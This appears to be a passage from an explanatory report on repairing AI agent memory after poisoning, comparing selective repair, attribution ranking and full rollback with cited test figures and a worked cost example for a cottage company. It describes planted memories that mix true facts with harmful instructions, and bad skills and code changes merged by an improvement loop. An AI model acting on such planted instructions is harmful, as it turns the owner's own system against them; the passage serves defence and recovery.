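The opposite mistake is to remove an item that has good independent evidence. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an affected item if at least one source outside the affected set supports it. This can be too lenient because the method doesn't check whether that source supports the whole item. For example, if the cottage company had separate measurements showing that calendar downloads are slow, they would justify keeping the report of slow downloads, but not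 the claim that the login check is to blame.

Some memory entries combine a true fact with a harmful instruction. *memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery test with 30 planted memories. Every automatic method that avoided destroying good memories failed on these mixed entries. The paper's tool sets them aside for a person to separate the fact from the instruction. Lineage and rollback helped with other entries, but detectors that looked for suspicious content did little better than leaving the memory unchanged.

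When there are no lineage records, an owner can still test which memories caused the harm. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much each memory contributes to a harmful result, looks for entries that fit oddly with the rest, and ranks the suspects for removal. In the paper's own tests, removing the suspects greatly reduced attacks. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, however, an adapted version removed only 31.1% of the faulty memories, even with access to the answer key. An owner can reasonably use such a ranking to choose which memories to read first, but removing the suspects doesn't establish that the system is clean.

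### When a full rollback is cheaper

A full rollback returns everything to an earlier version and then puts back the good work done since. Selective repair removes only the affected items. *Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar) compared the two on eight short series of tasks. When agents stored memories as separate entries, selective repair took 9 further model calls and rollback took 17, and both kept the same amount of useful memory. When the memory was a single summary that the agent kept rewriting, selective repair always had to fall back on a rollback, so it saved no model calls.

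Selective repair can also miss causes that bring the fault back. In Wang and colleagues' main test of 150 cases, redoing only the affected steps that mattered to the answer fixed 85.3% of cases, but 26.6% of the repaired cases failed again when the researchers repeated the request. Redoing almost every step fixed 84.0%, and only 7.1% of the repaired cases failed again. By this measure, about 63% of all cases stayed fixed with selective repair and 78% with the broader method, which needed about four times as many model calls. Wiping the whole memory fixed 40.7% of cases and destroyed every legitimate memory.

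For an improvement loop, people's time is probably the larger cost. A full rollback takes less of it when

g × a < s + k × b

where g is the number of good changes since the suspect record, a is the time to check and restore each one, s is the time to trace the damage, k is the number of affected items and b is the time to repair each one.

Suppose the cottage company has merged 35 changes from the loop since 2 March, including the two bad code changes and four bad skills. After a rollback, restoring the other 29 at 20 minutes each would take nearly ten hours. Selective repair using lineage records would take four and a half hours, with one hour for tracing and half an hour for each of the seven derived items. Rollback would have been faster if the company had discovered the problem when there were 13 or fewer good changes to restore.

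Without lineage records, someone would have to read all 35 changes to find the bad ones. At 20 minutes each, that takes almost 12 hours, and the repairs bring the total to about 15. Rollback is then the better choice, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise every bad skill. However, the restored version has to predate the attack. If the attacker had also planted an undiscovered record in February, the version from 1 March could already contain its effects. The company also has to reinstall any security updates made since 1 March before it puts the site back online.
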